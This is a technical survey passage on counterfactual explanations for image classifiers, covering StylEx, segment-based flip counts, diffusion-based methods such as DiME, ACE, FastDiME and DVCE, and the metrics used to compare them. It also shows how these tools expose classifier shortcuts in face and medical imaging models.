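Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues applied StylEx to classifiers of cats and dogs, wild cat species, perceived gender, perceived age, plant leaves, retinal photographs and 200 species of bird. All the classifiers were at least 95% accurate. For six of them, the researchers took 1,000 random images and measured how many changed class when they edited up to ten of the top attributes. They compared StylEx with two alternatives that used a standard StyleGAN2, one with AttFind and the other with the coordinates whose values differed most between the classes.

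| Classifier | StylEx | AttFind, standard generator | Coordinates that differ between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Wild cats | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Cats and dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |

The last column is low because a coordinate can differ between young and old faces without affecting the classifier. Measuring effects directly, as AttFind does, accounted for most of the improvement on faces. Training the generator with the classifier barely improved the face results, but it was essential for retinas, where the standard generator drew only healthy eyes. Cats and dogs look so different that it took 40 attributes to flip the classification of 94% of the images.

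These percentages show that combining several attributes can change the class. They don't show that each attribute has a consistent effect, because edits with no average effect can also flip every image, as the background patches did. The evidence for consistency comes from the averages that AttFind computes.

Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise the attributes. Participants watched two animations of one attribute and then chose which of two further animations showed the same attribute, so guessing would be right half the time. For gender, they were right 96.0% of the time with StylEx and 78.3% with the coordinates that differed between classes. The corresponding figures were 98.3% and 85.0% for age, 91.6% and 91.0% for leaves, and 93.3% and 65.0% for cats and dogs.

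A second group described attributes in up to four words. Everyone who saw one of the age classifier's top attributes used the word "glasses", and for all but one of the StylEx attributes, every description shared a word. So people agree about what they see in the animations. These studies did not test whether people would also draw correct conclusions about the classifier. Sixt and colleagues tested that with Two4Two.

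Other researchers could check StylEx's attribute search but not its training. Van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, report that Google had released one trained model, for perceived age, and could not share the training code. They rebuilt the system in different software, loaded the released weights and ran AttFind on 250 faces. They found the same top attributes as the original paper: skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses and white hair.

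A second replication, also titled *[Re] Explaining in Style*, trained new models on three sets of smaller images and tested them on 54 people. Its results support the original claims, although the images were too poor for a direct comparison. Image quality also fell as more attributes were edited, so some flips that need many edits may come partly from the damage to the image.

### What averaging leaves open

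AttFind returns a coordinate's index and a direction. People who watched the animations supplied the word "glasses", but the measured effect comes from everything the coordinate changes. If the coordinate also darkens the eyebrows slightly, glasses alone may have a smaller effect, or none. Averaging over more images doesn't fix this, because the same unwanted change recurs in every image.

Using the classifier to train the generator creates a further difficulty. The generator can reduce the classifier loss by reproducing the brown spots on a leaf, as intended, but it could also do so by adding a faint pattern that nobody would notice but that pushes the classifier's output to the right value. An edit could then have a large, steady effect that no real leaf would produce. Denton and colleagues' GAN was trained without the smile classifier, so its training did not reward such patterns. The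 surest test is to change the suspected attribute with a different tool, or to photograph leaves with and without it.

AttFind also tends to overestimate the effects it selects, because it picks the highest of thousands of averages, and an average can be high partly by luck. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) started with 5,952 coordinates. They dropped the first 2,048, which tended to make coarse and unrealistic changes, and searched the other 3,904.

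Suppose that none of these 3,904 coordinates has any average effect, and that each raises or lowers an image's logit by 0.5 at random. Averages over $n$ images will then scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. If the coordinates are independent of one another, the average farthest from 0 will typically be about 3.8 standard deviations away:

| Images | Standard deviation of an average | Typical largest average |
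|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.06 |
| 250 | 0.032 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 0.079 | 0.30 |

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues used 1,000 images, enough that chance alone produces only a small apparent effect. But AttFind removes images as it runs, so few may remain in later rounds. With 40 images, a coordinate with no average effect could appear to move the logit by 0.30.

Luck also exaggerates real effects. If the true average effects follow a bell curve around 0 with standard deviation $\tau$, and individual changes have standard deviation $\sigma$, the best estimate of the true effect behind a measured average $m$ is

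$$m \cdot \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}.$$

If $\tau = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, a measured effect of 0.40 corresponds to a true effect of about 0.39 when it comes from 1,000 images, but only about 0.25 when it comes from 40.

The remedy is to choose the attributes on one set of images and measure their effects on fresh images that were not used to select the attributes or train the generator. In the example with no real effects, the selected coordinate's expected average effect on fresh images is 0. Using fresh images corrects only for luck in the selection, so a coordinate that changes both glasses and eyebrows will still change both.

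### Attributes named by doctors

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues applied StylEx to eight medical classifiers. Three predicted cataracts, poor blood sugar control and low haemoglobin from photographs of the outside of the eye. Three predicted sex, smoking and high blood pressure from photographs of the retina, and two predicted abnormality and race from chest X-rays.

The selection rule differed from AttFind's. The program moved each coordinate up and down by four standard deviations and counted the images on which the prediction changed by more than 0.15. It kept coordinates that changed the prediction this much on a large enough share of images and in consistent directions. The researchers adjusted the required share by hand, usually to about 10%, so that roughly ten attributes would remain for each classifier. Attributes that passed for different classifiers are therefore not necessarily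 equally strong.

Forty-two attributes passed, and one expert in each field chose which of them a panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists would discuss in detail. The experts picked 15, favouring changes that were clear, distinct from one another and physiologically plausible. Preferring plausible changes makes sense when looking for new signs of disease, but it is risky when looking for shortcuts, which may well look implausible to a doctor.

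Some attributes matched medical knowledge. Opaque spokes in the lens raised the predicted probability of a cataract, and an enlarged left ventricle raised the predicted probability of an abnormal X-ray. Other attributes suggested shortcuts, such as thicker eyeliner, which raised the predicted probability of low haemoglobin and also of the patient being female. Low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, so the panel suspected that the classifier was using makeup as a sign of sex.

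The panel had to explain why each attribute might predict the label, which is harder than seeing what changed. Darker X-rays raised the predicted probability of abnormality. The panel hypothesized that portable machines, which hospitals use at the bedside for sicker patients, produce more uneven exposures. Even a visible change can be named inconsistently, as the paper calls this attribute over-exposure in its results and underexposure in its abstract.

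Collarbones appear higher in bedside X-rays, and the panel expected black patients to have more of these because of their higher hospitalisation rates. But higher collarbones lowered the predicted probability that a patient was black, the opposite of what this explanation implied. The panel then suggested that the data set was unusual, and bedside-style images did make up 75.9% of white patients' X-rays in it, compared with 68.9% of black patients'. This second explanation may be right, but it needs its own test because the panel proposed it after seeing the direction of the effect. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues present all of these explanations as hypotheses, and report that the experts couldn't describe some of the attributes.

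DeGrave and colleagues then tested one of their named attributes directly. They audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless skin growths that resemble it, including two from smartphone apps. They used progressive exaggeration but changed the discriminator to compare edited images with all real images, whatever their score. With this change, training no longer rewards altering features that the classifier ignores.

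For each original picture, the program made one version that the classifier labeled benign and another that it labeled malignant. Two dermatologists compared these versions with each other. If the generator brightened every picture it edited, both versions would be brighter, so the dermatologists would not mistake the brightness for something the classifier used. They worked independently, did not know which version was which or which classifier had guided the edits, and could describe any difference in their own words. They assessed pairs made from 100 pictures taken through a skin microscope and 92 ordinary photographs.

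A darker growth was the most frequent difference for every classifier, and it usually went with a malignant prediction, as it would for a dermatologist. The dermatologists also often noted pinker surrounding skin in one version, although pink skin is not an established sign of a benign or malignant growth. They noted this in 42% of the microscope pairs for a classifier modelled on a competition winner.

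DeGrave and colleagues point out that this percentage depends on how many images an attribute applies to, which changes the generator tends to make, how strongly the classifier responds and how easily a dermatologist notices the difference. It is therefore not an effect size, and dermatologists could fail to record a faint change that has a large effect on the score.

Making an image pinker doesn't require a generator, so the researchers shifted the colours of all 20,260 microscope images and ran the classifiers again. The outputs moved in the directions the dermatologists had recorded, with pinker images scoring as more benign on DeepDerm and more malignant on the smartphone app Scanoma. But the size of the change did not match how often the dermatologists had noted pinkness. They had noted it most often for the competition-style classifier, while the largest change in output, a fall of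 0.17, was DeepDerm's.

This is strong evidence of reliance on colour, because the dermatologists had seen edited versions of only 100 of these images and the colour shift involved neither the generator nor a person's judgement. The result also shows that counterfactuals can point auditors to an attribute that few of them would have thought to list. The researchers could not repeat the test for most of the other attributes, such as irregular pigment patterns, because no existing tool could reliably change one attribute without changing others.

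### Counting flips by image segment

Another way to combine many counterfactuals is to name the parts of each image before editing them. Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, use a segmentation model, which divides a photograph into regions and labels them "rock", "tree" and so on. Their program edits one segment at a time, by blurring it, recolouring it or painting something else in its place, and records whether the predicted class changes. For a label $l$, the count is

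$$\text{CoF}(l) = \sum_{x} \sum_{j} \mathbf{1}\left[\,\text{label}(S_x^j) = l \;\text{ and }\; g(i_x, S_x^j) \neq c_x\right],$$

where $S_x^j$ is segment $j$ of image $i_x$, $c_x$ is the original class and $g$ gives the class after the edit. Because the program tries every segment and reports every flip, it avoids the problem of a search that returns only one of many possible answers. Nobody has to interpret a coordinate afterwards, either.

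In one test, Hinns and Martens trained a classifier to recognise actions, using photographs in which all the climbers were on natural rock. Rock segments accounted for 46.2% of the flips for climbing, followed by trees at 11.7%. The classifier was 99.4% accurate on its training photographs but only 21.4% accurate on a test set with different backgrounds, where the climbers were on indoor walls. This is consistent with the classifier relying on the background, though a small network may also have memorised its training photographs.

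A segment's share of all flips also depends on how common the segment is. When the researchers replaced water with grass in photographs of rowing boats, rivers accounted for 55.1% of the flips and the sea for 44.9%. Rivers had the larger share only because the program edited more of them. Replacing a river flipped the class 68.8% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the sea.

The difference was much larger for a rare attribute. Hinns and Martens added watermarks to 10% of the horse pictures used to train a classifier of horses and zebras, which put watermarks in 5% of all the pictures. Removing a watermark changed the predicted class in 1.2% of all images, compared with 5.3% for trees and 4.6% for grass. Among images where the program detected a watermark, removing it changed the predicted class in 24.5%, the highest rate for any segment.

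Even the second figure is a flip rate, so unlike StylEx's averages it misses score changes that don't change the class. It also doesn't give the direction of the effect, although a table of the original and new classes would.

The editing tools add some uncertainty. When the program painted grass over water, it sometimes also altered the faces of people in the boat. In the watermark test, "banner" segments had a flip rate of 23.8%, almost as high as the planted watermark's, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the program blurred the banners and painted over the watermarks. A control edit that painted over a patch of the same size in another corner of the watermarked pictures would make the watermark result easier to judge by showing how many flips the painting itself causes.

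## DiME, ACE and FastDiME, diffusion search on faces and how it is scored

StylEx and the segment tables combine many edits to describe the classifier as a whole. Most diffusion methods return to searching for an edit that flips the classifier's decision on a single photograph. Researchers usually test them on CelebA, with one classifier for smiling and another for age, and compare them on a shared set of scores. The scores have improved quickly since 2022, but they mostly measure image quality, and a better image doesn't necessarily give better information about the classifier.

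### DiME, a clean picture at every step

*Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) introduces DiME, a method for steering a diffusion model with a classifier trained only on clean photographs.

1. The program adds noise to the photograph $x$, up to step 60 of 200.
2. From the current noisy image $x_t$, it runs the diffusion model without any steering until no noise is left. The result is a clean image $\hat x_t$.
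3. It passes $\hat x_t$ to the classifier and computes a loss, $\mathcal{L} = \lambda_c \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}(\hat x_t, y') + \lambda_p \mathcal{L}_{\text{perc}}(\hat x_t, x)$. The first term falls as the target class becomes more probable, and the second falls as the picture comes to resemble the original.
4. It uses the gradient of this loss to take one steered denoising step from $x_t$, then returns to step 2.
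5. Once the noise has gone, it checks the class. If the class hasn't changed, it starts again with a larger $\lambda_c$, and gives up after three values.

The steered step draws the next image from

$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(x_t) - \Sigma(x_t)\, g_t,\; \Sigma(x_t)\big), \qquad g_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\, \nabla_{\hat x_t} \mathcal{L},$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance that the diffusion model predicts for a slightly less noisy image. The exact gradient would have to pass back through every denoising run in step 2, which takes too much memory. DiME uses the formula for mixing an image with noise instead. That formula multiplies the clean image by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, so the program divides the gradient by the same factor.

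The first clean image takes 60 runs of the network, the next takes 59, and so on, which comes to about 1,800 runs for one photograph. To see whether the clean images were worth the cost, Jeanneret and colleagues tried cheaper sources for the gradient on a small set of faces:

| Source of the gradient | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| New clean image at every step (DiME) | 97.9% |
| Original photograph at every step | 70.0% |
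| Noisy image itself | 19.7% |
| No gradient | 8.6% |

The clean images clearly help. In the last row, adding noise and removing it again without any steering changed the class of about one face in twelve. Some of DiME's flips may therefore be due more to the denoising than to the classifier's gradient.

### ACE, an attack passed through a filter

A year later, the same researchers started from an adversarial attack, which alters pixels directly, and used the diffusion model only to clean it up. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, call this method ACE. Its first stage solves

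$$\arg\min_{x'} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}(F(x'), y') + \lambda_d\, d(x', x),$$

where the filter $F$ adds a little noise to the image, five steps out of 50, and removes it again. The filter erases most of the fine patterns that an ordinary attack relies on, so the attack makes progress only through changes that survive denoising, and these tend to be visible. The filter has so few steps that the exact gradient can pass back through all of them.

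Denoising may also change the hairstyle when the target is a smile. In its second stage, ACE therefore marks the pixels that differ most from the original and widens the marked area into a mask $m$. It then runs RePaint, an existing method for filling in missing parts of pictures, which starts each denoising step from a collage:

$$x_t' = m \odot x_t + (1 - m) \odot x_t^{\text{orig}}.$$

The edited image fills the area inside the mask, and the original photograph, with a matching amount of noise, fills the area outside it. Repeated denoising smooths the boundary, and the finished image matches the original outside the mask. This stage doesn't use the classifier, so it could in principle undo the change in the classifier's prediction.

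Jeanneret and colleagues also used ACE to look for weaknesses in a classifier. Many of the edits from "young" to "old" added a frown, so they photographed one person with and without a frown in the same setting, and the predicted class changed. The smile edits suggested that the classifier relied on high cheekbones and red cheeks. When tested, the classifier labeled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up raised the predicted probability of a smile further.

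Because these are photographs rather than generated faces, no generator could have introduced an extra change. The mouth also stayed still, whereas Denton and colleagues' edits towards "High Cheekbones" visibly altered it. But two photographs of one person show only that the classifier is sensitive to frowns on that face. The same test on a few hundred people would have measured an average effect.

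### FastDiME, one guess instead of sixty runs

Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, kept DiME's steering but replaced its slow second step. The diffusion model already predicts the noise in $x_t$, so their program, FastDiME, subtracts all of it at once:

$$\bar x_t = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

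This estimate is an average over all the clean images that could have led to $x_t$, so it looks blurred when $x_t$ is very noisy. Computing it takes one run of the network, whereas DiME takes up to 60. On 1,000 CelebA faces, DiME took 12 hours and 10 minutes, ACE about 2 hours and 18 minutes, and FastDiME 36 minutes.

FastDiME can also apply a mask, which brings the time to 46 minutes. Halfway through the denoising, it starts comparing each estimate with the original photograph and restores every area where the two hardly differ. The classifier keeps guiding the denoising while the mask is in use, so restoring these areas is less likely to undo the change in prediction than it is in ACE.

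A mask of this kind marks the pixels that have changed most so far, which may not be the ones that most affect the classifier's output. *MaskDiME* (2026) instead derives its masks from the classifier's gradients. RCSB, another recent method, confines the edit to selected regions.

### TIME, classes learned as words

All these methods need the classifier's gradients, which the owner of a commercial system is unlikely to provide. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) describes TIME, which needs only the classifier's predictions. TIME teaches new words to the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion.

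The program first learns a word for the data set as a whole. It leaves the diffusion model's weights alone and adjusts only the list of numbers that represents the word, until a prompt containing it helps the model to denoise the training images. It then learns a word for each class in the same way, using only the images that the classifier puts in that class. To edit a smiling face, it runs the denoising backwards with the prompt for "smiling" and then forwards with the prompt for "not smiling". At each forward step the predicted noise is

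$$\hat\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, C_{\text{target}}) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, C_{\text{source}}),$$

where the $C$s are the two prompts. The first term draws the image towards the target class and the second pushes it away from the original one. In a test on 1,000 faces, adding this push raised the flip rate from 75.9% to 92.9%.

On CelebA-HQ, a higher-resolution version of CelebA, TIME flipped 97.1% of the smile predictions and 89.9% of the age predictions. For age, only 79.3% of the edited faces still passed as the same person. On street scenes, where the classifier decides whether a car should stop or go, TIME flipped 81.8% of the predictions and often redrew most of the picture.

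Another weakness of the learned word as an explanation is that it captures whatever the images in a class have in common, including features the classifier ignores. If faces labeled "old" often have glasses, the word for "old" may add glasses even when they have no effect on the score. The same problem led DeGrave and colleagues to change the discriminator in progressive exaggeration. A flip in the classifier's label confirms that the edit as a whole worked, but it doesn't show which part caused the flip.

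### What changed in 2026

The fixed-noise method FiRe, from Zeng and colleagues, makes at most 15 updates to one noisy image and stops as soon as the target class reaches a probability of 0.85. It weakens the steering as the probability approaches that threshold. It also keeps a record of every region edited so far, so that later updates don't undo earlier changes, such as a partly formed smile. FiRe edits 1,000 faces in 6.4 minutes.

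Stopping early keeps the edit small. On CelebA-HQ smiles, the flip rate was 99.9% with or without early stopping, but without it the pictures were less realistic and more attributes changed. The smile edits stay neatly around the mouth partly because the researchers had the program select the most sensitive 5% of pixels. They used 12% for age. These settings roughly determined how local each explanation would be before the search began.

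Oueslati and colleagues' method, C-VCE, alters the generator itself by adding a "concept bottleneck" in the middle of the diffusion model. This layer represents the image as a list of named attributes, such as "smiling" and "young". To edit the image, the user changes an entry in the list, and the rest of the model denoises accordingly. A gradient-based mask protects the other areas of the image. A separate classifier then checks whether the edited face has the requested attribute.

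C-VCE was compared with L-DVCE, a relative of DVCE that corrects the classifier's gradient with that of a more robust classifier. For smiles, C-VCE flipped the classifier's prediction on 97.9% of the images, compared with 99.8% for L-DVCE, but changed the pixels about 31% less. A face detector failed on 2.4% of C-VCE's images and 3.8% of L-DVCE's.

When the researchers tried to add beards to women, L-DVCE succeeded on 74.8% of the images and C-VCE on only 1.3%. Bearded women are very rare in CelebA, and C-VCE had learned the correlations between attributes along with the attributes themselves. Oueslati and colleagues regard this as a sign that C-VCE is faithful to the data, but it would be a serious fault in an audit. An auditor who used C-VCE to add beards to women would find almost no effect on any classifier, because almost none of the edited pictures would show a beard.

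*CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to make the edit directly, so a new image needs no search or steering, as with progressive exaggeration. It pairs each training image with a similar one that the classifier assigns to the target class, and trains the network to turn the first into the second. A penalty during training also pushes the results towards the target class. The edit reflects differences between the paired images, so it too may include features that the classifier doesn't use.

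### What the scores measure

The scores for smile edits on CelebA look like this, in figures that Zeng and colleagues collected:

| Score | DiME | ACE | FastDiME | MaskDiME | FiRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 97.2% | 97.6% | 99.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| FID | 3.17 | 1.27 | 4.18 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| sFID | 4.89 | 3.97 | 6.13 | 3.29 | 3.14 |
| Same person | 98.3% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
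| Face similarity | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Attributes changed | 3.72 | 2.94 | 3.12 | 2.78 | 1.71 |
| Correlation difference | 2.30 | 1.73 | 1.91 | 2.41 | 2.59 |
| COUT | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.57 |

Lower is better for FID, sFID, attributes changed and correlation difference, and higher is better for the rest. The ACE column shows results for the version that measures distance by absolute pixel differences.

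Weng and colleagues measured a **flip rate** of 97.6% for ACE, so the search changed the classifier's decision for nearly every face. Jeanneret and colleagues had reported 99.9%. The gap is wider for age edits with the version of ACE that uses squared differences, for which Weng's group measured 77.5% and Jeanneret's 99.4%, although both used the same classifier and diffusion model. Weng's group found that these age edits gave the target class an average probability of only 0.61. Many of them probably lie just past the decision boundary, where a slight difference in processing could undo the flip.

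**FID** measures realism by comparing two sets of images. A standard vision network turns each image into a list of features, and the score is

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the features in each set. Researchers usually compare the edited faces with the very photographs they came from, so a program that changed nothing would get a perfect 0. Jeanneret and colleagues pointed out this bias and proposed sFID, which splits the photographs in half, edits one half and compares it with the other. ACE's score then rises from 1.27 to 3.97. For age edits on CelebA-HQ the correction even reverses a ranking, since one version of ACE beats DiME on FID, by 16.4 to 18.7, and narrowly loses on sFID, by 28.2 to 27.8.

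FID also normally covers only successful edits, so a method can score well by failing on hard images. DiVE, an earlier method based on a variational autoencoder, had an FID of 29.4 for smiles, but Jeanneret and colleagues found that it flipped only 44.6% of predictions. With a longer search, it flipped 92.0%, but its FID rose to 36.8.

**Face verification** is the share of edited faces that a face-recognition network matches to the original person. The network turns each face into a list of numbers, and two faces match if the cosine between their lists is above 0.5. Since nearly every recent method scores close to 100%, researchers now also report the average cosine, called face similarity, which is 0.87 for ACE. Both metrics measure whether the person is still recognisable after the edit. A high score doesn't mean the background is unchanged, because a face-recognition network is unlikely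 to respond to changes there.

The **mean number of attributes changed** comes from a separate network, the oracle $O$, which recognises CelebA's 40 attributes. For $N$ images $x$ with edited versions $x'$, it is

$$\text{MNAC} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \sum_{a} \mathbf{1}\left[\,O_a(x') \neq O_a(x)\,\right].$$

An edit that adds a smile and nothing else scores 1, and ACE scores 2.94. Jeanneret and colleagues argue that a low score, which suggests a precise edit, can mislead. If a classifier depends on several correlated attributes, a method that reveals all of them gets a worse score than one that edits only the mouth. An edit that flips the classifier's decision without adding a smile the oracle detects could score 0.

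Their alternative is the **correlation difference**. Let $c_{qa}$ be the correlation between the target attribute $q$ and another attribute $a$ in the data set's labels, and let $c'_{qa}$ be the correlation between the changes that the edits make to the two attributes, according to the oracle. Then

$$\text{CD} = \sum_{a} \left| c_{qa} - c'_{qa} \right|.$$

ACE scores 1.73 on this measure. DiME scores 2.30, barely better than the 2.36 from DiVE's longer search, although DiME's edits changed fewer attributes on average (3.72 compared with 4.63).

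However, the score compares the edits with the data, and the classifier may not use every correlation in the data. In Goyal and colleagues' bar images, for example, colour and orientation had a correlation of 0.8, if the two orientations were equally common, but the classifier ignored colour. An accurate counterfactual would rotate the bar without changing its colour. The correlation between the changes would then count as 0, and the method would receive a penalty of 0.8 even though it reflected the classifier correctly.

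**COUT** follows the classifier's output across a series of blends between the original and the edited image. A high value should mean that a small part of the edit causes most of the change in output. ACE scores 0.78, FastDiME 0.45 and FiRe 0.57. Weng and colleagues attribute FastDiME's low value to pushing the image well past the decision boundary, whereas ACE only just crosses it. Zeng and colleagues give the opposite explanation for FiRe's low value, that it stops soon after the boundary. Turning off early stopping raised FiRe's COUT from 0.62 to 0.66 on CelebA-HQ, which gives their explanation some support, but this increase is a small part of the gap between methods.

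**Diversity** is missing from the table because few papers report it. Jeanneret and colleagues ran DiME five times on each face and measured how much the results differed, on average, in the features of a vision network. DiME scored 0.213, and two versions of DiVE scored 0.044 and 0.086. ACE without its RePaint stage scored 0.110. A high score suggests that one photograph has many counterfactuals, which makes any single one less conclusive. But some of DiME's variety comes from parts of the picture that shouldn't have changed, such as the background.

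### Good scores without a consistent effect

Most of these scores measure realism or closeness to the original, and none estimates how an attribute changes the classifier's output across a population. With the invented smile classifier, the search limited to background patches flipped every photograph without touching the face. Every edited picture would therefore pass as the same person, and the oracle would count no changed attributes because it has no label for background patches. The search would equal or beat every method in the table on flip rate, identity and number of changed attributes, although no patch changes the classifier's output on average.

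Weng and colleagues also used FastDiME to measure an attribute's effect, by steering it with a different classifier from the ones being audited. They trained one network to recognise smiles and used it to add a smile to every unsmiling face and remove it from every smiling one. Then they gave the pictures to age classifiers that had not been used to make them. In the training data for these classifiers, 100%, 75% or 50% of the people in one age class were smiling, so smiling was a spurious attribute in the first two sets and uninformative in the third.

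They report the average change separately for smiling and unsmiling faces. With the signs arranged so that each figure is the effect of having a smile, the results are:

| Smiling in that age class | Mean absolute change | Effect on unsmiling faces | Effect on smiling faces | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.315 |
| 75% | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.14 | −0.04 | 0.09 | 0.025 |

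The last column is the mean of the two before it, because the test set had equal numbers of smiling and unsmiling faces. The classifier trained on balanced data has a mean absolute change almost half that of the most biased classifier, but an average effect less than a tenth as large. An auditor who looked only at the size of the changes would overestimate how much the balanced classifier relies on smiles.

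The two effects in the bottom row have opposite signs, which means the score fell both when the program added a smile and when it removed one. If smiling itself affected the score, reversing the edit would normally reverse the change. Smiles might matter differently for the two groups of faces, but the edit may also have changed something else, such as skin texture. Weng and colleagues warn that their generator can learn correlations from its own training data and sometimes changes more than the intended attribute.

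### When there are more than two classes

A counterfactual for smiling or age has only one other class to aim for. Kareem, Bosman and colleagues (2026), in *Does Target Class Matter?*, tested what happens when there are nine other classes. They ran five older methods, none based on diffusion, on nine networks and tried to move images into every other class. Six of the networks classified handwritten digits from MNIST, and three classified small photographs of animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10.

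The alibi-CF method is close to Wachter and colleagues' original search and uses no generator. Min-Edit, C-Min-Edit and PIECE search the latent codes of a GAN, and alibi-Proto-CF pulls the image towards a typical member of the target class.

| Method | MNIST, all attempts | MNIST, at least one target | CIFAR-10, all attempts | CIFAR-10, at least one target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Min-Edit | 68.7% | 98.8% | 99.3% | 100% |
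| Min-Edit | 61.7% | 97.6% | 98.5% | 100% |
| PIECE | 27.2% | 78.8% | 75.5% | 99.0% |
| alibi-CF | 60.6% | 76.6% | 91.7% | 100% |
| alibi-Proto-CF | 67.2% | 100% | 65.8% | 100% |

The second and fourth columns of figures give the share of images for which at least one target worked. PIECE succeeded in only 27% of all attempts, but a researcher who let each method aim for its easiest target would conclude that it worked on 79% of the digits. It turned a 4 into a 9 in 57% of attempts but a 7 into a 6 in only 9%. Many of the failures were searches that ran out of time, and excluding them raises these two rates to 78% and 17%. Kareem and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to searches confined to too small a space and to bugs in the published code.

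Because some class changes succeed more often than others, a collection of successful counterfactuals will contain many 4s that became 9s and few 7s that became 6s. An analyst who counts the features that changed will therefore learn mostly about the boundaries between digits that already look alike.

Kareem and colleagues compared three scores for realism, or plausibility, and found little agreement among them. IM1 tests whether a network trained to rebuild images of the target class rebuilds the edited image better than one trained on the original class. The second score measures how similar the edited image is to training images of the target class. The third, Moran's I, measures how closely neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and falls when an edit leaves scattered specks. The correlation between IM1 and the similarity score was 0.01 on MNIST and −0.07 on CIFAR-10. The correlation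 between Moran's I and the similarity score was slightly higher, at 0.26 and 0.17.

On both data sets, alibi-Proto-CF had the best average on IM1 and the worst on the other two metrics. One of its edits, meant to turn a 7 into a 3, had a checkerboard pattern in the corner. Kareem and colleagues suggest that assessing plausibility reliably may require human judges.

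## DVCE and RCSB, counterfactuals for ImageNet classifiers

ImageNet contains about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, such as "cheetah", "carbonara" and "steel arch bridge". Counterfactual search is harder here than on faces because the generator must be able to draw almost anything and each pair of classes needs its own kind of edit. Turning mashed potato into guacamole requires a new colour and texture, unlike adding a smile, which changes the mouth. StylEx would need a newly trained generator for every classifier, and its developers did not show that it works on ImageNet.

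The analyst also has to choose a target from 999 other classes. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Väth, Frühwald and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of this choice on six classes, pairing each with one close target, such as "leopard" for "cheetah", and ten others, most of them unrelated, such as "pizza" or "volcano". With a Swin Transformer, a modern classifier, the search flipped the prediction to the close target for 90% of images but to the other targets for only 55%.

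On faces, DiME and FastDiME got visible edits by giving the classifier a clean estimate of each noisy image. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, found that this was not enough on ImageNet. When they steered a photograph of a ladybird with the gradient of an ordinary classifier, a Swin Transformer, the probability of "weevil" reached 0.99 but the picture hardly changed. They attributed this to noisy gradients, which lead to changes like those in an adversarial example.

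### How DVCE steers an edit

DVCE uses a diffusion model trained without class labels, so any feature of the target class has to come from a classifier. Like DiME, it starts denoising from a partly noised photograph, in this case at step 100 of 200. The researchers also tried steps 50 and 150, and judged 100 the best compromise between staying close to the original and showing the new class.

At each step the program estimates the clean image in one go, as FastDiME does, and computes two gradients from it. One, $g_c$, points towards a higher log probability of the target class. The other, $g_d$, points towards a greater distance from the original, where distance is the sum of absolute pixel differences. The program scales both to length 1 and shifts the mean of the next denoising step:

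$$\mu_t = \mu_\theta + \Sigma_\theta \lVert \mu_\theta \rVert \left( 0.10\, \frac{g_c}{\lVert g_c \rVert} - 0.15\, \frac{g_d}{\lVert g_d \rVert} \right).$$

Here $\mu_\theta$ and $\Sigma_\theta$ are the diffusion model's predictions, as in DiME. The scaling matters because raw gradients vary greatly in length between images and classifiers, so weights that suit one photograph can give poor results on another. Blended Diffusion, an earlier editing method, uses raw gradients. When the DVCE researchers adapted it to turn a weasel into a guinea pig, the final probability of "guinea pig" ranged from 0.05 to 0.97 across six settings. DVCE uses the same two weights for every image and classifier.

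DVCE uses a second, adversarially robust classifier to get visible changes from an ordinary one. Robust classifiers are trained on deliberately attacked images so that small pixel changes barely affect their output. Their gradients tend to form recognisable features such as fur or petals, but the classifiers are less accurate. The one in DVCE gets 57.9% of ImageNet images right, compared with 87.3% for the Swin Transformer.

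Let $v$ be the gradient of the classifier under examination and $w$ that of the robust one. All the directions within 30° of $v$ form a cone. If $w$ lies inside the cone, DVCE follows $w$. Otherwise it follows the direction on the edge of the cone that is nearest to $w$:

$$u = \cos 30^\circ\, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert} + \sin 30^\circ\, \frac{w_\perp}{\lVert w_\perp \rVert},$$

where $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ at right angles to $v$. If the two gradients are themselves at right angles, a small step along $u$ raises the examined classifier's log probability at 87% of the fastest possible rate, and the robust classifier's at 50%.

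### How much of the picture comes from the robust classifier

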